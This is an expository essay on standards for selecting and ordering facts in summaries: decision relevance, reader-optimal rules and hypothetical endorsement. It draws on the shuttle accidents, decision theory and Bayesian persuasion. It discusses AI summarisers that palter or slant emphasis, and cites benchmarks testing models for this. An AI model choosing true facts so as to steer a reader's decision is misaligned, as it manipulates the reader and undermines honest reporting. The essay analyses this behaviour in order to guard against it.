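# Decision relevance and hypothetical reader endorsement as standards for choosing which facts to put first

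## What is at stake in choosing which facts a reader sees first?

Anyone who shortens a long record for a busy reader must decide which facts to show and which of them to put first. Doctors do this in referral letters, auditors do it on cover pages, and language models do it in the digest at the top of an inbox. The choice affects what the reader does next, and it can mislead her even when every statement she sees is true. Decision theory, information economics and moral philosophy each offer a standard for choosing well. In all three, the writer is the person or AI system that selects and orders the facts, and the reader is whoever sees the result and then makes a decision.

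Take a reviewer at a company that processes card payments. An update to the payment software is ready, and she must either approve it for release or hold it back. The engineers have run 2,000 tests. The results fill several hundred pages, which make up the full record, and she has a few minutes before her next meeting. So she reads a summary of three sentences. It might be this one:

> Of 2,000 tests, 1,988 passed. Nine of the twelve failures came from a broken test machine. The update closes two known security holes.

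Or it might be this one:

> In three tests under heavy load, the software charged a customer twice. Nobody has rehearsed withdrawing the update once it is live. The update closes two known security holes.

Both summaries come from the same record, and both are accurate. A reviewer who read only one of them would probably approve after reading about the 1,988 passes and hold after reading about the double charges. The sentence on the broken machine is true, but it could lead her to assume that the other three failures were just as harmless, when they were the double charges. Researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a misleading impression. *JANUS* (2026) tests language models for paltering and for slanted emphasis and order.

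The order of facts can have the same effect as omitting some of them. Suppose the summary includes all five facts, but the reviewer stops reading after three. If the writer puts the pass count, the broken machine and the security holes first, the reviewer in effect gets the reassuring version.

Something similar happened in January 2003, after insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers used slides to brief managers on the likely damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reprinted one slide with notes by Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying information. Under a title containing the reassuring word "conservatism", the slide had 11 short sentences at six levels of importance. The most important fact was at the very bottom, where the engineers estimated that the debris was 640 times larger than the pieces in the test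 data behind their damage model. Tufte proposed the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. Columbia broke up on its return. The board treated the slide as one failing among many, including the managers' refusal of the engineers' request for more pictures of the shuttle, so we can't know whether a better slide would have changed the outcome.

With the shuttle Challenger, seventeen years earlier, the problem was omission. On the night before the launch, managers discussed whether cold weather would harm the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they compared only the earlier flights on which the seals had shown heat damage. There were seven, at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, with no visible pattern. The comparison left out the 17 undamaged flights,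 all at 66 degrees or above. When those flights are included, the seals show damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or warmer and on all 4 of the flights at 63 degrees or colder. Nobody had to hide data for this to happen. The commission found that neither NASA nor its contractor Thiokol had carried out the full analysis. Thiokol's engineers had raised low temperature as a concern a year before, in an 18-page briefing, but it had been reduced to a one-page chart by the time the matter reached NASA's top review, and the commission found no mention of temperature in that review's report.

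### Why not include everything?

Including every fact doesn't solve the problem, because readers have a limit on how many facts they can take in or how much time they can give. If the writer hands over all 2,000 test results, the reviewer still reads only a few minutes' worth, and page order or luck determines which ones. The damage briefing on Columbia ran to 40 minutes even after cuts to fit the schedule, and it reached the managers who had to decide as a three-minute item. The shuttle programme also kept a list of critical hazards that came close to leaving nothing out. It had 5,396 entries, 4,222 of them in a class whose failure would destroy the craft and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, and more than 36 per cent of the waivers had gone ten years without review. Hazards on the list were recorded but effectively hidden, and the Columbia Accident Investigation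 Board judged a system of that size "exceedingly difficult to manage".

Courts have faced the same problem in company law. US rules require management to send shareholders a statement of the relevant facts before a vote. An appeals court had held that this meant every fact a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court found that standard too low, because managers afraid of liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", which would not help them decide. The court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, but did not require proof that the fact would have changed the vote. Under this test, management has to leave some facts out, and chooses which to include by their importance to the shareholder's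 decision.

A writer who includes every fact still has to choose which to put first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon describing an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation if they are told that 90 per cent of patients survive than if they are told that 10 per cent die. Even if the surgeon gives both figures, one has to come first.

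### The example in numbers

In decision theory, the reviewer's *payoff* is what she gains or loses from an action once the truth is known. In this example, approving a sound update is worth 10 to her, approving a faulty one is worth −40, and holding either is worth 0. Her *prior belief* is the probability she assigns to the update being faulty before she reads anything. If 1,000 of every 10,000 such updates are faulty, her prior is 10 per cent.

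The *expected payoff* of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Approving has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 and holding has 0, so her *best action*, the one with the highest expected payoff, is to approve. If the update is faulty with probability *p*, the expected payoff of approving is 10 − 50*p*. This is negative when *p* is above 20 per cent, and she should then hold.

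Now she learns about the double charges. Heavy-load tests are crude and sometimes produce faults that never occur in live use, so the double charges suggest that her update is faulty but don't prove it. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 faulty updates and 900 of the 9,000 sound ones fail in this way. Hers is then one of 1,500 such updates, of which 600 are faulty, so her *updated belief* that it is faulty is 600 ÷ 1,500, or 40 per cent. If 450 of the faulty updates and 8,550 of the sound ones do as well on the tests as hers did, the pass count alone instead lowers her belief to 450 ÷ 9,000, or 5 per cent.

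Finally, suppose she has both facts, and that neither fact makes the other more or less likely among the faulty updates or among the sound ones. Then 270 faulty updates and 855 sound ones match both facts, so the probability of a fault is 24 per cent.

| Facts that reach the reviewer | Probability of a fault | Expected payoff of approving | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5 | Approve |
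| Pass count only | 5% | 7.5 | Approve |
| Double charges only | 40% | −10 | Hold |
| Both | 24% | −2 | Hold |

Given both facts, holding is the better choice by a narrow margin. If the writer shows only the pass count, the reviewer approves because she values approval at 7.5, but on the fuller evidence it is worth −2. If both facts are on the page and she reads only the top line, swapping the lines reverses her decision. This assumes she takes each fact at face value. A warier reader would ask why the writer showed only the pass count, and might hold for that reason alone.

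A wary reader wants to know how the writer chooses the facts. A *selection* is the set of facts shown in one case, with their order and emphasis. A *selection rule* is the policy that determines what the writer would show for each record that might have come up. One writer may follow the rule "always put the pass count first", and another may follow the rule "put first whatever favours approval". On this record both rules produce the same top line, so the reviewer cannot tell from it which rule the writer followed. On a record with 1,700 passes out of 2,000, the first writer would still open with the pass count, even though it is bad news, while the second would open with something else. Much of what a reader can fairly object to is in the rule, and a single summary reveals little about it.

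### Legitimate, as distinct from accurate

A selection of facts is legitimate here if the reader has no good complaint about whose purposes it served. This is separate from accuracy, since a fact-checker would pass every line of both summaries. Recent work on misleading content has started to treat the two separately. *RCMN* (2026), a dataset of influential public messages, puts omission and selective presentation in a different category from fabrication. Four of the five AI models tested on it were worse at recognising omission than fabrication. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.63 on fabrication and 0.46 on omission, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The gap is only suggestive, because such scores also depend on how common each category is. However, *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found something similar with news previews, as general-purpose open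 models often judged misleading omissions to be harmless.

A good result doesn't make a selection of facts legitimate either. A security officer who wants the update held might show the reviewer the double charges and hide the pass count. The reviewer then holds the update, which is the right decision given both facts. But she believes the chance of a fault is 40 per cent when it is 24 per cent, because the officer wanted to frighten her, and she could reasonably object if she found out. Philosophers mostly support this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports few if any defences of the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

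The reviewer's complaint has to be justified, though, and it has to concern the writer's purposes. A writer who picked the facts to help her decide, and whose update then failed through bad luck, can answer that complaint. A writer who carelessly missed the double charges owes her an apology for the work, but that is a different grievance, roughly the one the Challenger commission had against NASA's managers. The hard case is a writer who does not care whether the facts at the top bear on the reviewer's decision. The philosopher Michael Klenk would count that indifference as manipulation too.

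Writers have to put something first, so they cannot avoid influencing the reader, but they can still choose what to use that influence for. Pointing out that something has to go first therefore does little to justify a particular choice. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a packed subway car, where some bumping is inevitable, who uses the crush to shove a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The shove is not excused by the fact that passengers will bump into one another anyway.

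Current work on AI distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by how the influence operates. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as having open goals and offering relevant facts and sound reasons that the other person can think over, while manipulation bypasses or weakens her capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction and acknowledges that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends.

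Selecting true facts is hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. It resembles persuasion in that each sentence states a relevant fact and the reviewer is free to think it over. But some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, and by that definition nearly every short summary is suspect, since a reader rarely sees what was left out. Robert Noggle proposed a more useful test in 1996. He argued that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. One of his norms concerns attention, which goes wrong when a person dwells too much on something less relevant to the choice at hand, as the reviewer does when reading about the broken test machine. How to measure relevance, and who should decide it, remain open questions under this test.

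The three standards differ in how the writer should choose which facts to put first. Under *decision relevance*, the writer ranks the facts by how much each would improve the reader's decision and puts the most useful ones first. Under *reader-optimality*, the writer uses the selection rule with the highest expected payoff for the reader, not for the writer. Under *hypothetical endorsement*, the test is whether the reader would approve of the selection if she knew the full record and how the writer had chosen from it.

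## What does it mean to rank facts by their effect on the reader's decision?

A writer who ranks facts by decision relevance needs to measure how much each fact would help the reader choose well. Decision analysts have had such a measure since 1966, when the engineer Ronald Howard published "Information Value Theory" (reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity before a decision, and calculated the *value of information* as the expected payoff of deciding with the answer minus the expected payoff of deciding without it.

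### What a fact is worth before anyone sees it

The reviewer in the payment example can work out the value of the heavy-load test before she opens the record. Of every 10,000 updates like hers, 1,500 fail the test, and she would hold those, for a payoff of 0. The other 8,500 pass, and since only 400 of them are faulty, she would approve them all. Her total payoff would be 8,100 × 10 − 400 × 40 = 65,000, or 6.5 per update averaged over all 10,000. Without the test, she would approve everything and get 5 per update, so the test result is worth 1.5 per update to her.

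The same calculation for the pass count gives 1.75 per update. Of the 10,000 updates, 1,000 pass fewer tests than hers did, and 550 of those are faulty. Approving all 1,000 would lose her 17,500 in total, and holding them avoids that loss.

Neither number could have come out below zero. The table below splits each action's expected payoff according to the result of the heavy-load test.

| Action | Share from updates that fail | Share from updates that pass | Total |
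|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | −1.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better action in each column | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Without the result, the reviewer has to pick one row and take its total, but with it she can take the larger entry in each column. The sum of those larger entries can never be less than either row's total, so the value of information is never negative. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 1996) gives this proof, which assumes that the information is free and that the reader uses it rationally.

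But the value is zero if the same row has the largest entry in every column, because the reader then does the same thing whatever the result. De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that information is worth something exactly when some possible result would make an action that had looked best no longer the best.

It follows that a fact has no value of its own, apart from a particular reader and her decision. Suppose the heavy-load test is just as reliable as before, but the reviewer starts with a different belief about how likely a fault is:

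| Chance of a fault before the test | Value of the test result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 40% | 0 |

At 1 per cent, even a failed test would raise the chance of a fault only to about 6 per cent, and she would still approve. She would still hold at 40 per cent if the test were passed, because the chance would only fall to about 23 per cent. The test is most valuable at 20 per cent, where she is undecided and either result would determine her choice. De Lara and Gossner show more generally that information is most valuable to an undecided reader. So a writer can't rank facts by this standard without knowing roughly what the reader already believes and what she stands to gain or lose.

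In Howard's example, the value of learning a fact is far out of proportion to how uncertain the fact is. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing its own cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, its best bid is 1.25 and its expected profit is 27/96. Learning its own cost would add just 1/96 to that profit. Learning the rival's bid would add 27/96, even though its range is only twice as wide. The rival's bid is worth more because the company can do more with it. Once the company knows that bid, it can go slightly lower and win whenever the contract is worth having.

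### What a fact is worth to a writer who has read the record

The buyer of information averages over the results that might come up. A writer condensing a record has already seen the results, so most of that average concerns things that didn't happen. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Matthew Barry, an engineer at NASA, designed a measure for this situation. Their 1995 paper, *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, calls it the expected value of revealed information. This report calls it the *value of revealing* a fact, and the writer can calculate it in four steps.

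1. Using the full record, estimate how likely each possible state of the world is, and find the action with the highest expected payoff. No selection of facts can lead the reader to do better than this.
2. Hide part of the record, and find the action that looks best on the facts still showing.
3. Go back to the full record and work out the expected payoff of that action.
4. Show one more fact and repeat steps 2 and 3. The change in the payoff is the value of revealing that fact.

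Suppose a reader sees only the facts in *S* and chooses the action that looks best. Let *V*(*S*) be the expected payoff of that action, given the full record. The value of revealing a further fact *e* is *V*(*S* + *e*) − *V*(*S*), which is zero if the fact doesn't change the action.

The reviewer's full record contains both the good pass count and the double charges. Given that record, approving is worth −2 and holding is worth 0.

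| Facts shown | Her action | Payoff on the full record | Gain over showing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Approve | −2 | – |
| Pass count only | Approve | −2 | 0 |
| Double charges only | Hold | 0 | 2 |
| Both | Hold | 0 | 2 |

The double charges now come first, with a value of 2, and the pass count scores 0. Before anyone had seen the results, the pass count ranked above the heavy-load test, at 1.75 to 1.5. Both orders are correct for their purpose. A company designing a summary template for all its future updates should use the value of information, because it has to choose before it knows what the tests will find. A writer with one finished record can use the value of revealing, as long as the reader takes the facts at face value and infers nothing from the writer's choice of them.

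### Reading time and real readers

Reading takes time, which matters in an emergency, so Horvitz and Barry made the payoff depend on when the reader acts as well as on what she does. Each extra fact delays her action, which can lower the payoff of every option and change which option is best. Suppose the delay from reading each line lowers the reviewer's payoff by 0.5. Showing only the double charges is then worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, showing only the pass count is worth −0.5, and showing both is worth 2 − 1 = 1. Unlike the basic version, this measure gives the writer a reason to stop adding facts.

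The calculation so far also assumes that the reader draws the right conclusion from whatever she sees, which trainees often fail to do. Horvitz and Barry's most general measure, the expected value of displayed information, uses the probability that the actual reader would take each action instead of assuming she takes the one that looks best. The full record still determines how good each action is.

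Suppose a new reviewer doesn't know how seriously to take heavy-load tests, and after reading about the double charges she still approves 70 per cent of the time. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × −2 = −1.4, so the fact is worth 0.6 to her, compared with 2 to an expert. If the writer adds that four in ten updates that fail this test are faulty, and she then approves only 10 per cent of the time, her expected payoff rises to −0.2. The explanation is therefore worth 1.2, twice as much as the fact alone. A writer who modelled only expert readers would have scored the explanation at zero.

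The probabilities are hard to get. Horvitz and Barry asked people who trained shuttle engineers to describe what trainees believed. The trainers found it easiest to start from the expert model of the engines and delete the distinctions that a trainee would miss. Predicting actions from the resulting model of the trainee's beliefs required another assumption, either that trainees choose whatever looks best to them or, more cautiously, that they become more likely to choose an action as it looks better. Horvitz and Barry worried about how much work this took. They recommended the general measure for training and the simpler one for live operations, where only experts made the decisions.

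### What NASA built

The engineers worked at Mission Control in Houston, where they monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion. During a burn, when the shuttle fires its large manoeuvring engines, a fault could leave them very little time to decide whether to continue, stop or switch to a backup arrangement. Continuing with a fuel fault could destroy the engine or the whole craft, while stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. The engineers worked from a crowded main screen, and when something looked wrong they called up more screens full of tables of numbers.

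The Vista project began in 1991 to improve these screens. Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues described its first prototype in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*. The prototype estimated the probability of each fault from the sensor readings and enlarged the panel for whichever engine seemed to be malfunctioning. It also listed the possible faults twice, first ranked by likelihood and then by likelihood multiplied by the harm a late response would cause. An unlikely fault could therefore reach the top of the second list if delay would be disastrous.

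Its successor, Vista-II, went into service in 1993. *Vista Goes Online*, which Barry, Horvitz and colleagues wrote while NASA was still certifying the program, explained how it chose what to show. When the probability of a fault passed a threshold, the program replaced a short summary with a detailed list. It also ranked four possible actions by expected payoff. The payoffs came from surveys of all the flight controllers who did this job, so the ranking reflected the readers' judgement of what mattered. Controllers could change the threshold and open any other display from a menu.

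One feature let the program stop updating its estimates once it was confident enough about a fault. New information was deliberately left out because some faults give a clear signal at first and then start to look like something else, and the later readings would have led the controllers away from the right answer.

Vista-II ranked faults by probability and actions by payoff, and it used probability thresholds to decide how much detail to show. None of this used the value of revealing. In 1995, only a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, ranked the data by their effect on the decision, highlighting the most valuable readings in colour. Horvitz and Barry expected NASA to certify it within a year. They reported that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but they gave no figures on whether anyone made better decisions with it. So Vista shows that engineers can work out the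 probabilities and payoffs that the measure needs, at least for a well-understood machine with a short list of faults, but not that people decide better when a program ranks facts this way.

### Moving a decision and improving it

"Effect on the decision" can mean how far a fact moves the decision or how much it improves it, and a fact can move a decision a long way while making it worse. For example, suppose a software release is safe with probability 0.6. The person in charge gets a payoff of 1 for releasing it if it is safe or holding it if it isn't, and 0 otherwise. The record shows that a test failed, which on its own lowers the chance that the release is safe to 0.4. It also shows that the test was broken, which brings the chance back up to 0.65.

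| Facts shown | Chance of being safe, as the reader sees it | Her action | Payoff on the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | Release | 0.65 |
| A test failed | 0.40 | Hold | 0.35 |
| A test failed, and that test was broken | 0.65 | Release | 0.65 |

The failed test has a large effect in the first sense because it changes her decision, but it moves her from the better option to the worse one. On the full record, releasing is worth 0.65 and holding is worth 0.35, so she loses 0.30 if she sees only this fact. A writer who ranks facts by how much they move the reader would put the failed test first, and if she stopped reading there, she would do worse than if she had read nothing.

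This loss of 0.30 is consistent with the proof that information never has negative value. The proof concerns an average over everything the record might have contained, and the loss belongs to one particular record. Suppose half of all failed tests turn out to have been broken. For the chance that a release is safe to average 0.4 across the two halves, releases with a genuine failure must be safe only 15 per cent of the time. For those releases, learning about the failure raises the payoff from 0.15 to 0.85, a gain of 0.70. Averaged over both halves, always reporting failures gains 0.20 per failed test, so it is a good rule even though it does harm on this record.

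A fact can also change the reader's beliefs a lot without changing her decision. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, give the example of Switzerland's search for a place to bury nuclear waste. Geologists compared three sites, partly by the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some unknowns could change that probability substantially without changing the choice of site. Others had a smaller effect on the probability but were more likely to change the choice, and Straub and colleagues argue that further study should focus on those.

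They make the same point with a choice between three systems for protecting against some hazard. The total of purchase price and expected damage would be €18.31 million for the system with the lowest price, €15.84 million for the middle one and €17.12 million for the most expensive, so the buyer should take the middle one. News that the lowest-priced system is weaker than everyone thought could raise its expected damage by millions. Engineers often measure how far a factor moves an estimate, and such a measure could rank this news near the top. Its value of information would be zero, because the buyer was going to reject that system anyway.

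Improvement is the better reading for a writer who wants to help, but one weakness is that it relies on the writer's understanding of the full record. Suppose the writer believes the test was broken when it was working. She calculates that mentioning the failure would leave the reader 0.30 worse off, so she leaves it out. The reader releases and ends up 0.70 worse off than if she had held. Ranking facts by how far they move the reader would have avoided this mistake, because the writer would have included the failure whether or not she thought it was misleading. Horvitz and Barry saw this danger and wanted future systems to detect when their models were incomplete and when the human was likely to know better.

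Another weakness is that the measure gives the top score to any page that leads to the right action. The security officer who frightened the payment reviewer by showing her only the double charges scores 2, the same as a writer who shows both facts, although the officer leaves her believing the chance of a fault is 40 per cent when it is 24. Horvitz and Barry even suggest looking for the smallest set of facts that leads to the best action, while making it easy for the user to ask for more.

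The inflated belief starts to matter when she has a further decision to make. Suppose that after holding the update she can order a rewrite, which gains 7 if there is a fault and loses 3 if there isn't. At 40 per cent the rewrite looks worth 1, but on the full record it is worth 0.24 × 7 − 0.76 × 3 = −0.6. With only the officer's page, she would order the rewrite and expect to lose 0.6, so adding the pass count is worth 0.6. Part of the problem with the officer's page was therefore that the calculation covered only one of her decisions. The measure includes only the decisions the writer lists, and a writer can rarely list everything a reader will do with what she has learned.

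The value of showing a fact also depends on what the reader has heard elsewhere. In the broken-test example, showing both facts scores no better than showing neither. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that a colleague has already told her about the failure, she would wrongly hold in those cases without the explanation. Showing both facts is then worth 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. Horvitz and Barry note that the writer can include this kind of uncertainty in the general measure.

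### Why the best facts can make a poor page

Scoring every fact separately and choosing those with the highest scores fails when facts repeat each other. Suppose the reviewer has time for two lines, and the candidates are the number of tests passed, the percentage of tests passed and the result of the heavy-load test. Before anyone knows the results, the number and the percentage are worth 1.75 each and the heavy-load result is worth 1.5, so separate scoring fills both lines with the number and the percentage. But once she reads that 1,988 of 2,000 tests passed, the figure of 99.4 per cent tells her nothing new, so the two lines together are worth only 1.75. The number and the heavy-load result together would be worth 1.975. On her actual record, the repetitive page leads her to approve at an expected loss of 2.

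Scoring facts separately also fails when they are useful only in combination. Suppose a different update has two components that work together only if their versions match. Each is independently equally likely to be the old version or the new one, so the chance of a mismatch is 50 per cent. The payoffs are the same as before, so approving is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, and the reviewer holds. Learning one component's version leaves the chance of a mismatch at 50 per cent, so she still holds. If she learns both versions, she knows whether they match, and half the time she can approve for a payoff of 10. Together the two facts are worth 5, but each alone is worth nothing, so separate scoring would rank both below every fact of even slight value.

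Howard's bidding example is a mild case of the same thing. Knowing its own cost is worth 1/96 to the company and knowing the rival's bid is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum, because the company needs both facts to win every profitable contract and turn down every unprofitable one.

A better method is to pick the most valuable fact first, then keep picking the fact that adds the most to those already on the page. Computer scientists call this a greedy method, and it handles repetition well. Once the number of tests passed is on the page, the percentage adds nothing and the heavy-load result adds 0.225, so the heavy-load result goes second.

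How well the greedy method does in general depends on whether the facts have diminishing returns. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2005) defines a measure as having diminishing returns, or being *submodular*, if adding a fact to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. If adding facts also never lowers the measure, and an empty page scores zero, the greedy method is guaranteed to score at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, as high as the best possible page of the same length. This guarantee comes from the operations researcher George Nemhauser and colleagues.

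The value of information meets the other conditions but does not have diminishing returns, as Krause and Guestrin (2009) proved in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*. The matching versions show this, since the second version is worth 5 after the first and nothing before it. Facts don't have to interlock in some special way for this to happen. Krause and Guestrin's example uses two ordinary pieces of evidence that point independently to the same truth. An item is equally likely to be positive or negative, and someone has to label it or leave it unlabelled. A correct label earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, and no label earns 0. Each of the two signals is right three times out of four.

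Suppose a correct label scores 1, a wrong label scores −3, and leaving an item unlabeled scores 0. If a person has one signal that is right 75% of the time, following it has an expected score of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as leaving the item unlabeled. If she has two independent signals of this kind, she can label the item when they agree and leave it when they don't. Both are right 9 times in 16 and both are wrong once in 16, so her expected score is 9/16 − 3/16 = 6/16. Krause and Guestrin explain that a person sometimes needs several observations before she is convinced to change her action. This applies to anyone who needs two warnings before she stops a project, and a writer who scores each warning separately will leave both out.

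A writer could get the guarantee back by measuring how much the facts reduce the reader's uncertainty instead. Krause and Guestrin (2005) show that this reduction does have diminishing returns when the facts are independent of one another once the truth is fixed, as the two signals are. The table compares the two measures on the labelling example, with uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

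| | First signal adds | Second signal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in uncertainty | 0.19 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Gain in expected payoff | 0 | 0.375 |

Under the first measure, which counts how far facts move the reader's beliefs, returns diminish and the greedy method works well. Going back to that measure would give the writer a guarantee about the method's performance, but the measure gives its highest score to a signal that, on its own, does not improve the reader's decision.

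Horvitz and Barry suggest another shortcut for highlighting facts that are already on a screen. The program hides one fact at a time, leaves the rest showing, and calculates what the reader would lose. This works well for the matching versions, because hiding either one loses the full 5, so both are highlighted. But it fails when facts repeat each other. If the screen shows both the number and the percentage of tests passed, hiding either loses nothing, so neither is highlighted, and someone who deleted both for that reason would lose the 1.75 they provide. Adding facts one at a time finds duplicates but misses combinations, while removing them one at a time does the reverse. Comparing every possible set would avoid both errors, but a long record has too many sets to compare.

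Combinations of facts can also prevent any single ranking from suiting every reader. Suppose the record of the two-component update has a third fact, whether the update completed a trial run. One in five updates with matching versions has done so, and no mismatched update has. This fact is worth 1, because in one case out of ten the reviewer learns from it that she can safely approve. If she reads only one line, it should be this one, but if she reads two, they should be the two versions, which are together worth 5. The best single line doesn't appear on the best two-line page, so no order is best for both kinds of reader. The greedy method would put the trial run first, after which neither version alone would add anything, so its two-line page would be worth a fifth of the best one.

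The right order then depends on how likely she is to keep reading. If the trial run comes first, the page is worth 1 whether she reads one line or both. If the versions come first, it is worth nothing if she stops after one line and 5 if she reads both. The versions should therefore go first if she is more than 20 per cent likely to read the second line.

The writer can often avoid the problem by combining the facts into one statement. "The two components have matching versions" fits on one line and is worth 5 by itself. "A test failed, but the test was broken" can't mislead a reader who stops at the end of the line. Horvitz and Barry did something similar by scoring related readings in groups, which Vista's designers had set up in advance for each engine. That works for combinations the designers foresaw, but if two readings from different groups matter only in combination, each group still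 scores zero when the program scores it alone.

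## How does a selection that serves the writer differ from one that serves the reader?

The writers in the examples so far wanted the reader to decide well, but many writers want a particular decision. For example, the team that built an update may also write its summary, and that team usually wants the update released. Such a writer would like the *writer-optimal* rule, the selection rule with the highest expected payoff for the writer rather than the reader. The writer-optimal and reader-optimal rules can produce the same page for many records, so a comparison has to cover every record that might come up.

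### How a writer gains from a reader who knows the rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The same numbers can describe software releases. Suppose 30 in every 100 releases are safe. The reader scores 1 for approving a safe release or holding an unsafe one, and 0 for a mistake, so she approves when a release has at least a 50 per cent chance of being safe. The writer scores 1 for every approval, safe or not. Before seeing any record, the writer chooses a selection rule, tells the reader what it is and sticks to it. Economists call this *commitment*.

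If the writer reports nothing, the reader holds every release. If the writer always reveals the truth, she approves only the 30 safe ones. The writer can get more releases approved by giving a favourable report to all 30 safe ones and to 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half the releases with a favourable report are then safe, which is just enough for her to approve them. She therefore approves 60 per cent of all releases, even though she knows that 70 per cent are unsafe.

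| Selection rule | Releases approved | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 70% |
| Writer-optimal | 60% | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 100% |

The writer can't push approvals any higher. If a share *q* of the unsafe releases get a favourable report, a release with such a report has a 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*q*) chance of being safe, which falls below 50 per cent once *q* exceeds 3/7. More generally, a rational reader's beliefs after each possible page must average out to her initial belief. Here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that her rationality puts no other constraint on the writer.

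The reader gains nothing from this selection. She is right about 70 releases, the 30 safe ones she approves and the 40 unsafe ones she holds, but she would also have been right about 70 if she had held everything. A favourable report leaves her exactly undecided, so holding would have been just as good, and after an unfavourable one she holds anyway. Because no report makes holding, her usual action, the worse choice, the reports have no value to her by De Lara and Gossner's condition. If they take any time to read, she would be better off ignoring them.

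The writer could do all of this without lying, by reporting the result of one test suite, chosen because every safe release passes it and so do 3 in 7 of the unsafe ones. The statement "Passed the standard suite" would always be true. Similarly, the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has to report the full outcome of the investigation, but he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order.

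When the reader already does what the writer wants, the writer's best rule is to tell her nothing that could change her mind. The payment reviewer approves by default because only 10 per cent of her updates are faulty. A team that wanted approval would fill her page with true facts that don't affect her decision, and she would earn 5 per update. If the page identified the faulty updates, she would earn 0.9 × 10 = 9.

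One defence of the writer-optimal rule is that the release reader knew the rule, drew the right conclusions, and on average did no worse than with no report. That may be a fair answer from a prosecutor, since a judge expects a prosecutor to take a side. It is weaker from a writer whose job was to summarise the record for the reader, because that writer had the information to make her right every time and used it to get 60 approvals.

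The conflict disappears if the writer's payoffs match the reader's. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for the writer whenever the writer's payoff, drawn as a curve against the reader's belief, bends upwards. A writer who gains and loses exactly what the reader does has such a curve. A company could therefore make the two rules agree by having the team that writes the summary pay for failed releases.

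### Why a reader with unlimited time should get everything

Full disclosure is the best rule for a reader who can read the full record without spending time or effort. The reason rests on a definition from the statistician David Blackwell. In *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), one source of information is more informative than another if, for every possible set of actions, a person with the first can match any results that a person with the second could get.

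Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone with the first source could imitate the second without knowing anything more about the truth. In the release example, suppose the reader knows which releases are safe. She can mark every safe release "favourable" and, for each unsafe one, draw a slip from a hat containing seven slips, three of them marked "favourable". This recreates the writer's reports, so she can achieve anything with the truth that she could achieve with those reports, and she can ignore the slips and do better. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, also proved the converse in general, so one source is better for every reader only if she could use it to imitate the other.

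Blackwell's result is stronger than the earlier result that free information never has negative value, which compares having a fact with not having it for one particular reader. Under Blackwell's result, a writer who shows everything can be sure of serving the reader without knowing her payoffs or beliefs. This applies only to a reader on her own, since other people may behave differently once they know what she has learned.

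A writer who has to leave something out usually loses this certainty. In the payment example, neither the pass count nor the heavy-load test can be used to reproduce the other, so neither is better for every reader. The reviewer loses 40 by approving a faulty update. A second reviewer, at a bank, might lose 150, with everything else the same. She would hold the update by default, and a good result on either test would be enough to make her approve it.

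| Loss from approving a faulty update | Value of the pass count | Value of the heavy-load test |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

If there is room for only one, the payment company should show the pass count and the bank should show the heavy-load test.

### What a limit on the page changes

If the reader's limited attention allows only a few possible messages, the writer has to use the same message for different records. The best rule for the reader is then the grouping that harms her decisions least.

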